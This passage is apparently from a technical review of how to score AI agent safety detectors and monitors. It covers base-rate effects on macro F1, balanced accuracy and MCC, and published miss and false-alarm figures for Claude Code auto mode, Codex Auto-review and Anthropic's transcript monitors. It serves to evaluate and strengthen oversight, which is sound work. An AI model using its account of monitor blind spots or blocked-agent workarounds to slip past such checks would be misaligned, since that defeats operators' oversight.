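| System | Average over six benchmarks | Average without AgentHazard |
|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | 88.2 | 85.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2 | 82.3 |
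| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B | 77.7 | 78.2 |

RePolicy-4B keeps its lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses its advantage over GPT-5.4, however, and AgentDoG 1.5-4B draws level with AgentDoG-4B.

The same thing can happen with macro F1. When Jiao and Anderson held each benchmark out of training, their plain probe averaged 62.6 and AgentDoG-4B 61.1. Without AgentDojo, the benchmark with by far the lowest base rate, the probe averages 63.3 and AgentDoG-4B 65.0. AgentDoG-4B scored 41.5 on AgentDojo. A detector that flagged 58% of trajectories at random would score about 41 there and 50 on a balanced set, so part of AgentDoG-4B's low score could come from the base rate. How much can't be determined from macro F1 alone, and the probe's score would also change at another base rate.

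The probe's average has a published margin of error of ±1 point, which covers only the choice of trajectories within each benchmark. Leaving out AgentDojo changed the difference between the two detectors by more than three points, so the choice of benchmarks can add more uncertainty than that margin covers.

An average can also combine two quite different results. In the held-out test, the multi-layer version of TACIT led AgentDoG-4B by an average of 4.6 points. Jiao and Anderson report that both averaged 77.5 on the three benchmarks that the AgentDoG developers had used in their own evaluation. On the other three, TACIT led by 9.2 points.

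### Recomputing scores at a common base rate

The simplest repair is to publish the four counts for each detector on each benchmark. Readers could then calculate any of these measures at any base rate. Publishing both class F1 scores and the class sizes works almost as well. If U is the unsafe-class F1, S the safe-class F1 and N the number of trajectories, and the detector makes at least one error, then

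number truly unsafe + number flagged = 2N(1 − S) / (2 − U − S).

Multiplying this total by U/2 gives the true positives. For AgentDoG-Qwen-7B on HINTBench, U is 0.843, S is 0.123 and N is 536, so the total is 909. The guard therefore flagged 509 trajectories, of which 383 were unsafe and 126 safe. Macro F1 alone does not determine these counts.

Opitz's prevalence scaling uses such counts to calculate the score a detector would have if the classes were equally large. Two results from different benchmarks show its effect. On HINTBench, where 75% of trajectories are unsafe, GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.72. On OpenClawBench, where 14.8% of the test trajectories are anomalous, GPT-5.4 had a two-class macro F1 of 0.60, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results with "anomalous" as the unsafe class.

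To compare the results, scale each to 100 unsafe and 100 safe trajectories while keeping the recall and false positive rate the same:

| | GPT-5.5 on HINTBench | GPT-5.4 on OpenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| False negatives | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| False positives | 40.4 | 34.8 |
| True negatives | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Safe-class F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
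| Macro F1 at a 50% base rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Macro F1 at the original base rate | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The 12-point difference disappears, so it came from the base rates. Each model ran on only one benchmark, so the models may still differ in ability, and one benchmark may be harder than the other.

A 50% base rate is a convenient common standard, but the choice of base rate can change which detector ranks first. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B scores 48 on HINTBench as released, ahead of LlamaGuard3-8B at 29, but on the balanced version it scores 40 to LlamaGuard3-8B's 41. If each detector kept its recall and false positive rate at AgentDojo's base rate of 18%, AgentDoG-Qwen-7B would score 22 and LlamaGuard3-8B 50. A team that knows roughly what share of its own trajectories are unsafe should use that share as the base rate. A benchmark paper could report results at two or three base rates.

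Recomputing the scores gives more weight to whichever class was small in the original data, whose error rate is the less certain of the two. GPT-5.5's false positive rate on HINTBench has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points because it is estimated from 136 trajectories. The calculation is impossible for AgentHazard, which has no false positive rate to use.

### What still differs at the same base rate

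Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and reweighting cannot remove that difference. Jiao and Anderson ran AgentDoG-4B on all the trajectories in three benchmarks and found a macro F1 of 91.7 on R-Judge, 61.3 on ATBench and 43.3 on TraceSafe. All three have base rates between 48% and 53%, so base rates cannot explain the 48-point difference between R-Judge and TraceSafe.

Scores can differ just as much within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues also made a balanced set of 800 partial trajectories, in which the unsafe ones stop right after the agent's first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.4 on these and 82.1 on the balanced set of complete trajectories. ShieldAgent scored 50.1 on the complete synthetic trajectories and about 78 on a balanced set of 60 trajectories reconstructed from failures and normal runs in a company's safety audits. Sixty trajectories are too few for a reliable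 ranking, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a difference of 28 points is too large to be due to chance alone.

Benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. AgentDojo counts only injected tasks that the agent carried out, while HINTBench counts only the agent's own failures that could have serious consequences. ASSEBench has a strict and a lenient standard for ambiguous behaviour. Switching between them can change the base rate, but it also changes which verdicts are correct. If a guard flags an ambiguous run that is unsafe only under the strict standard, the flag is a true positive under that standard and a false positive under the lenient one.

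## Choosing between detectors: macro F1 against balanced accuracy

Recomputing macro F1 at a common base rate makes scores from different benchmarks easier to compare. Another option is a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, and Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy. They consider a developer who wants to know which of several models breaks a policy most often. The developer uses an LLM judge to label a sample of each model's responses, and has to choose the judge that compares the models best.

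Suppose a share x of a model's responses truly break the policy. A judge with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR will flag a share

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x).

For two models whose true violation rates differ by Δx, subtracting one equation from the other gives

Δy = (TPR − FPR) · Δx.

The judge therefore shrinks every true difference by the factor TPR − FPR, or Youden's J. For example, a judge with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 14.5% has a J of about 0.61. If two models break the policy in 10% and 5% of their responses, this judge flags 20.6% and 17.6%, so a true difference of five points looks like three. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order.

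Collot and colleagues also want a measure that is unaffected by swapping the class labels or by changes in the share of violations in the labelled data. Macro F1 meets only the first requirement. They decided against reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, because one judge may have better recall and another a better false positive rate, leaving it unclear which to choose.

### Two judges, four false alarms per extra hit

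Their first case is the pair of judges described earlier, tested on 1,000 responses with a base rate of 8.3%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
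| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

B has the higher macro F1 and A the higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge and that selecting by macro F1 gives the wrong choice.

The choice depends on how heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm, because A raises four extra false alarms for each extra hit. Macro F1 weights a miss like 2.7 false alarms here, as calculated earlier, while balanced accuracy weights it like 11 (917 / 83). Four lies between the two, so only balanced accuracy ranks A higher.

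### A simulation of 100,000 choices

To test their argument more broadly, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The models' true violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%. They measured each judge's quality by the share of the ten model pairs it put in the right order. They then used each metric to choose a judge on a separate labelled set.

| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
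|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 of the violating class | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy did best, but its lead over macro F1 was fairly small. The exact figures are uncertain because the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The appendix also varies both sizes from 25 to 51,000, and balanced accuracy did best throughout.

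A bigger problem is that the simulation draws each judge's true and false positive rates independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so half the judges flag harmless responses more often than violations. Seven in eight scenarios contain at least one such judge. Balanced accuracy rules these judges out because they score below 0.5, but the F1 of the violating class may not. On balanced data, a judge that flags 95% of violations and 97% of harmless responses has an F1 of 0.65, about the same as one that flags 50% of violations and 5% of harmless responses. Few developers would seriously consider the first judge. Drawing only judges that beat chance would better test choices like the one between A and B.

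The simulated models also broke the policy in about a quarter of their responses on average. Collot and colleagues repeated the test with rare violations in the labelled set used to choose the judge, and balanced accuracy again had the smallest loss, but they did not make violations rare in the models being compared.

### Noise matters as well as shrinkage

A judge that shrinks differences isn't necessarily worse at comparing models, because the shrinkage can be undone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates on human-labelled data and using them to correct its raw rate. Solving the first equation above for x gives

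x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

After this correction, A and B would both show the five-point difference on average. But dividing by J also magnifies the random error from using a limited sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected rate. The part that comes from sampling a model's responses is proportional to

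y(1 − y) / J².

A high J reduces this noise, but so does a low flag rate y, and B flags fewer responses than A. The table shows how many responses per model each judge would need, under this formula, to measure the difference between two similar models with a standard error of two percentage points. The calculation treats the judges' error rates as known.

| Models' true violation rate | Responses needed with A | Responses needed with B |
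|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,702 | 1,529 |
| 5% | 1,921 | 1,863 |
| 8.3% | 2,090 | 2,127 |
| 20% | 2,601 | 2,973 |
| 50% | 3,285 | 4,518 |

The two judges are almost equally good at comparing models at the labelled set's base rate, although their balanced accuracy differs by six points. B is slightly better when fewer than about 7% of trajectories contain violations, and A is much better when violations are common.

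Collot and colleagues' second case is a clearer counterexample. At a base rate of 20%, one judge catches 25% of violations with a false positive rate of 2.5%, while another catches 20% with no false alarms. The first has higher balanced accuracy (0.61 to 0.60) and higher macro F1 (0.64 to 0.62). By the same calculation, however, the first judge would need about 6,400 responses per model and the second 4,800, because having no false alarms outweighs the second judge's slightly lower J.

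A measure that accounts for both effects already exists. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the verdicts, with both coded as 0 or 1. It can be written as

MCC = J · √[x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))].

At a given violation rate x, the judge with the higher MCC therefore needs fewer responses. MCC is 0.427 for A and 0.423 for B in the first case, and 0.35 and 0.41 for the two judges in the second. However, MCC depends on the base rate. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate that a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.70 when half the cases are positive and 0.07 when one in a thousand is. A developer choosing a judge by MCC would have to compute it at roughly the violation rate expected of the models.

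All of these comparisons assume that a judge has the same error rates on every model, but Collot and colleagues acknowledge that some judges favour responses from related models. Suppose two models both break the policy 5% of the time, but judge A's false positive rate is two points higher on one of them. After correction, that model would appear to break the policy about three points more often. Human labels for a sample of each model's responses would reveal this error, but no single score for the judge would.

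### When a verdict blocks an action

A developer can subtract the expected number of false alarms from an estimate, but can't undo the interruption to someone's task when a guard wrongly stops an agent. The number of false alarms therefore matters directly for a guard, and it depends on the base rate. If 1% of runs were unsafe and A and B kept the same error rates, A would catch about 19 more unsafe runs than B in every 10,000 and raise about 690 more false alarms. A would then raise about 36 extra false alarms for each additional unsafe run it caught, compared with four at a base rate of 8.3%. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B.

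Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this change because the weight it gives to a miss rises just as fast, from the equivalent of 11 false alarms to 99. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this objection to using J to set thresholds for medical tests. A doctor doesn't normally consider a missed disease worse because the disease is rarer in another town, but using J implies that it is. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a guide to using J for diagnostic tests, likewise treats the relative importance of the two errors as a clinical decision, not a statistical one.

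An example from Baygin and colleagues shows how much the costs matter. They chose five thresholds for one simulated detector on validation data, then applied them to 2,000 test cases with a base rate of 10%. They assumed a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The last column gives the recalculated cost if a miss costs only twice as much. The macro F1 and balanced accuracy are calculated from the same error rates.

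| Rule for choosing the threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 cases, miss = 20 | Cost per 1,000 cases, miss = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 414 | 90 |
| Highest J | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 308 | 110 |
| Highest positive-class F1 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 474 | 78 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 274 | 184 |
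| Lowest cost, miss = 20 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 280 | 136 |

When misses are expensive, the threshold with the highest macro F1 has the highest cost of the five. When misses are cheaper, it has the lowest cost, and the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy costs about 40% more. Neither measure is a safe default for a team that can even roughly estimate the cost of a miss.

### Comparing each faulty run with its clean original

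A judge can also score well on balanced accuracy by detecting differences between test cases that have nothing to do with safety. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrates this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of the run, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check or an invented promise in the reply. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

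Mohammadi tested a rule checker and four judges built on small open models. Three judges read every step, and the fourth read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The macro F1 and balanced accuracy in the table are calculated from the published rates, with "faulty" as the unsafe class.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | F1 of the faulty class | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | Paired discrimination |
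|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.60 |
| Reply only, 14B model | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | +0.16 |
| All steps, 14B model | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | +0.83 |
| All steps, majority of three 14B verdicts | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.81 |
| All steps, 8B model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, yet its F1 on the faulty class was higher than the rule checker's. Macro F1 and balanced accuracy both rank the 8B judge last, and they rank all five judges in the same order. Mohammadi reports recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) first because they don't depend on the share of faulty runs, which the test design fixed at 75%.

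Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. The reply-only judge shows why this is useful. Four of the six fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged, so this judge reads the same text for the faulty run and its clean original and cannot tell them apart. It still flagged 109 of these 200 faults (54.5%), compared with 33% of the clean runs, which would give it a J of 0.215 and a balanced accuracy of 0.61 on these faults.

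This apparent skill comes from the mix of cases. The judge tended to flag replies that granted a refund, including 23 of 34 clean ones. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed on a request because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Refund cases made up about two thirds of the 200 faults but only a third of the clean runs. Comparing each fault with its own original removes this imbalance, and paired discrimination on these four types is exactly zero.

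When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the same four fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both runs. The judge was flagging less often whether or not a fault was present, but recall alone would have made this look like a loss of skill.

Paired discrimination requires a clean original for each faulty run. TraceSafe and HINTBench could supply many of these, since their creators made unsafe trajectories by altering safe ones, but trajectories collected from working agents rarely come in pairs. Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, the rule checker found 13 faulty ones. The agent had stopped too early in all 13. A judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50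 early stops the program had inserted.

Even with a good design, 100 clean runs are too few to estimate a low false positive rate precisely. The 14B judge that read every step flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 3.6%. At that upper limit, its precision would be about 0.55 if 5% of real runs were faulty.

### What scores add to verdicts

The comparisons above treat A's and B's verdicts as fixed. If both judges also produced scores, a developer could move A's threshold until its false positive rate matched B's 7.5%. If A's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes, its recall would then be about 63%, compared with B's 57%. A would be the better judge at that false positive rate, and the choice would no longer depend on how harmful a miss is. With only 83 violations, though, the margin of error on B's recall is about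 11 points, so the evidence for A would be weak.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a direct way to compare detectors. It suits a team that knows how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. The chosen rate has to be realistic, because one detector can have higher recall at a 10% false positive rate and another at 1%.

AUROC summarises performance without requiring a choice of threshold, but it includes false positive rates that no team would accept. On the data that Collot and colleagues used, J had a correlation of 0.88 with AUROC and 0.56 with F1. Li's simulation from the previous section also shows a limit of balanced accuracy. Li retrained the models at each base rate and kept the threshold at 0.5. When only 8% of cases were positive, recall fell almost to zero, which pushes balanced accuracy towards 0.5. Balanced accuracy is therefore independent of the base rate only if recall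 and the false positive rate stay the same, and both can change when a detector is retrained but its threshold is kept fixed.

Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, depends on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues repeated every negative case in a balanced dataset 99 times, which left each class's score distribution unchanged. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is closer to what a reviewer would experience when most flags are false.

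A threshold that meets a limit on recall or false alarms still has to come from separate data. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests detectors for agents that drift from their assigned role, reports precision and F1 at recall levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. It sets the threshold for each level using the scores of the drifting test trajectories, and warns that these thresholds are for diagnosis only. Several detectors have a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 at all three levels, which is what flagging everything would give on balanced data.

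Some recent papers on guards report enough for readers to make their own choice. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that monitors agents as they run, reports F1, the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervened, and its false positive rate on safe runs. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which introduces a guard for agents that operate computers, reports precision and recall as well as accuracy because guards with similar accuracy can make very different errors. In its tests, Qwen3Guard had 100% precision and 10.8% recall on ATBench. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories, that would give a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and a macro F1 of about 0.44, and a reader could not tell from either number that every flag was correct.

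## Detectors in use: rare unsafe trajectories and the cost of false alarms

Unsafe trajectories are usually much rarer in real use than in benchmarks. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 trajectories are unsafe, and an operator uses the earlier detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. It catches 80 unsafe trajectories, misses 20 and raises 9,990 false alarms, so reviewers would read about 125 safe trajectories for every unsafe one they found. The operator could not estimate the number of false alarms from the detector's average macro F1 of 0.85 on balanced benchmarks.

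For half the flags to be correct, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 80, which is a false positive rate of 80/99,900, or 0.08%. With recall r and base rate p, the required false positive rate is

r × p / (1 − p).

Most benchmarks are too small to confirm a rate this low. Even a detector that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 3,700 safe trajectories to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.08%. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) lists 503 safe trajectories in ATBench, 204 in a version for the agent OpenClaw and 250 in a version for the coding agent Codex, for a total of 957.

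### What developers have published

Developers have published few figures on monitors of agents in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at Uber. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives figures for monitors that read transcripts of AI activity at Anthropic.

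| Monitor | What it checks | Share flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Single actions | Not published | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 17% of 52 real dangerous actions |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to act outside a restricted area | About 1% of requests | Not separated from correct denials | 10% of synthetic cases where the agent oversteps its instructions |
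| ADR at Uber | Agent sessions | Not published | None on 260 harmless benchmark tasks | 14 of 42 benchmark attacks |
| Anthropic's transcript monitors | Transcripts | 0.1% to 0.2% | Not published | Not published |

None of these accounts gives all three of recall, false positive rate and base rate for the same traffic, so nobody can calculate a monitor's macro F1 in use from them. The first two monitors check actions one at a time, so false alarms add up over a session. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, a harmless session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

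### One classifier at two settings

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tuned the first stage for high recall and accepted a false positive rate of 8.5%. The second stage reduces that rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

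Anthropic does not publish how often its agents attempt something dangerous, so the table assumes 100 dangerous actions out of 100,000. The last row shows the macro F1 that the same error rates would give on a balanced benchmark.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| False alarms | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |
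| Macro F1 at this base rate | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 at a 50% base rate | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On a balanced benchmark, the first stage alone would score one point higher in macro F1 than the complete classifier, even though it would wrongly block 21 times as many actions in use. That one-point difference is well within the margin of error, because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The difference in false alarms is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 real actions.

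With both stages, half the blocks would be correct if about one action in 200 were dangerous. With the first stage alone, one action in 12 would have to be dangerous for half the blocks to be correct. Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and the system stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports new figures on recall but no new false positive rate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted, while the testers caught only 14%. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. But if the earlier false positive rate of 0.4% applied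 at Gusto, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 checked actions would include a false alarm. The share of sessions with a block is therefore little help in estimating how many of the blocks were correct.

The testers' poor results also make OpenAI's figures harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false positive rate would be 0.9%. But users who approve most of the dangerous commands they see would also have approved some requests that Auto-review correctly denied. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

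### How many alerts are correct

Uber's detector caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in a benchmark built from the company's own records. Its precision was 100% and its macro F1 was 0.89.

Even so, 260 tasks are too few to rule out many false alarms in production. With no false alarms in 260 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 1.4%, which would mean up to 140 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Li, Hu and colleagues deliberately prioritized precision because each false alarm can start an expensive investigation. One of the rival detectors they tested wrongly flagged 40 of the 260 harmless tasks. At that rate, Uber would get about 1,500 false alarms a day.

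Uber reports 97.2% precision in production on a narrower task, detecting only leaked passwords, keys and other credentials. Its filter flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were genuine.

Anthropic's transcript monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Even if every flag were wrong, their false positive rate would not be much above 0.2%. At a rate of 10%, they would raise between 5 and 10 million false alarms a week. People review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. A random sample of that size would measure precision to within about 14 percentage points, but AI agents often review flags first, so the 50 that people see may not be random.

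### A human audit of a safety judge

False alarms can also distort research that uses a judge's flags as data. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether office assistants become less safe as they store more past emails and notes in memory. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the assistants' replies, then had a person check 855 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same message, one with memory and one without. They called a violation memory-induced if only the reply with memory was unsafe and the unsafe content came from memory.

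| | Replies without memory | Replies with memory | Memory-induced violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 | 177 | 81 |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 | 287 | 161 |
| Agreement | 95.4% | 86.7% | 90.6% |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Macro F1 at a 50% base rate | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

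The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. The judge found every memory-induced violation that the human found, but half of those it reported were false alarms. It agreed with the human 90.6% of the time, only 0.1 percentage points more than a judge that never reports a memory-induced violation would have.

Over three balanced benchmarks with these error rates, the judge's macro F1 would average 0.94. That average suggests about one wrong verdict in 16, but it does not show that half the reported memory-induced violations are false. If 1% of replies contained such a violation, only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

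Almost half of the disagreements arose because the judge treated ordinary office work as a violation. In one case it flagged a reply that gave a student his own graduation status. In another it flagged a reply for revealing a patient's information, although the reply never mentioned that patient.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that their measured violation rates are upper bounds, which is reasonable because the judge missed few violations. They also argue that the judge's errors cannot have caused the rise in violations as memory grew, since no type of error depends on how much is in memory. This is less convincing, because the judge's false positive rate was 4.5% on replies without memory and 16.5% on replies with it. If having some memory raises the false positive rate, having more might raise it further. Their separate test of agents with access to a computer's files provides better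 evidence, because it used a program instead of a judge to search for exposed credentials and violations still increased with memory.

### Setting a threshold from a review budget

An operator can set a threshold based on how many flagged trajectories reviewers have time to read. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 trajectories a day and its reviewers can read 50. The operator would run the detector on 10,000 recent trajectories and set the threshold just below the 50th highest score. This method needs no labels, but the operator would have to repeat it when the agents or their tasks change.

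*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar method but sets the threshold from harmless trajectories alone, which keeps the false positive rate the same however common misuse is. The two methods give nearly the same threshold when misuse is rare. Both can fail if many trajectories have the same score. If 2% of harmless trajectories receive the highest possible score, even the strictest threshold that flags anything will produce about 200 false alarms a day, four times what the reviewers can read.

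The operator also needs to know how many unsafe trajectories the detector will catch at that threshold. If 10 of the 10,000 daily trajectories are unsafe, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags about 1,007 trajectories a day at its original threshold, eight of them unsafe. Reviewers who read 50 randomly chosen flagged trajectories a day would find an unsafe one about twice a week.

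Raising the threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.5% would let the reviewers find many more unsafe trajectories with the same amount of reading. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, recall at that threshold is about 33%, and the reviewers would find about three unsafe trajectories a day. If the unsafe scores were spread twice as widely as the safe ones, a detector with the same original error rates would have a recall of 58%, and the reviewers would find almost six.

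Both versions of the detector have the same macro F1 at the original threshold, so the operator cannot use macro F1 to determine which result to expect. The operator would need recall at several low false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and the number of safe and unsafe trajectories behind each figure. A benchmark paper could report these. The company has to supply the number of trajectories per day and the time available for review.

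### Setting a threshold from a cost ratio

A company with no fixed limit on reviews can instead decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. If the detector's scores are reliable probabilities, the cost rule for thresholds converts that number into a threshold. Otherwise, the company can compare the misses and false alarms at each available threshold.

For example, on Anthropic's figures, with 100 dangerous actions in 100,000, using both stages catches 83 of them and raises 400 false alarms, or about five for each dangerous action caught. Using the first stage alone would catch about 10 more but add some 8,100 false alarms, or nearly 800 for each additional catch. Using both stages is therefore better than using the first stage alone or no classifier if missing a dangerous action is as bad as about 5 to 800 false alarms.

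If one action in 100 were dangerous, that range would be about 0.5 to 77 false alarms. A company that considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms should therefore use both stages at the lower base rate and only the first stage at the higher one.

A company can estimate its base rate from its reviews. If reviewers confirm three unsafe trajectories a day and the detector catches about a third of all unsafe trajectories, there are probably around nine a day. The estimate depends heavily on recall, which the company has to measure on known unsafe trajectories, including some the detector did not flag.
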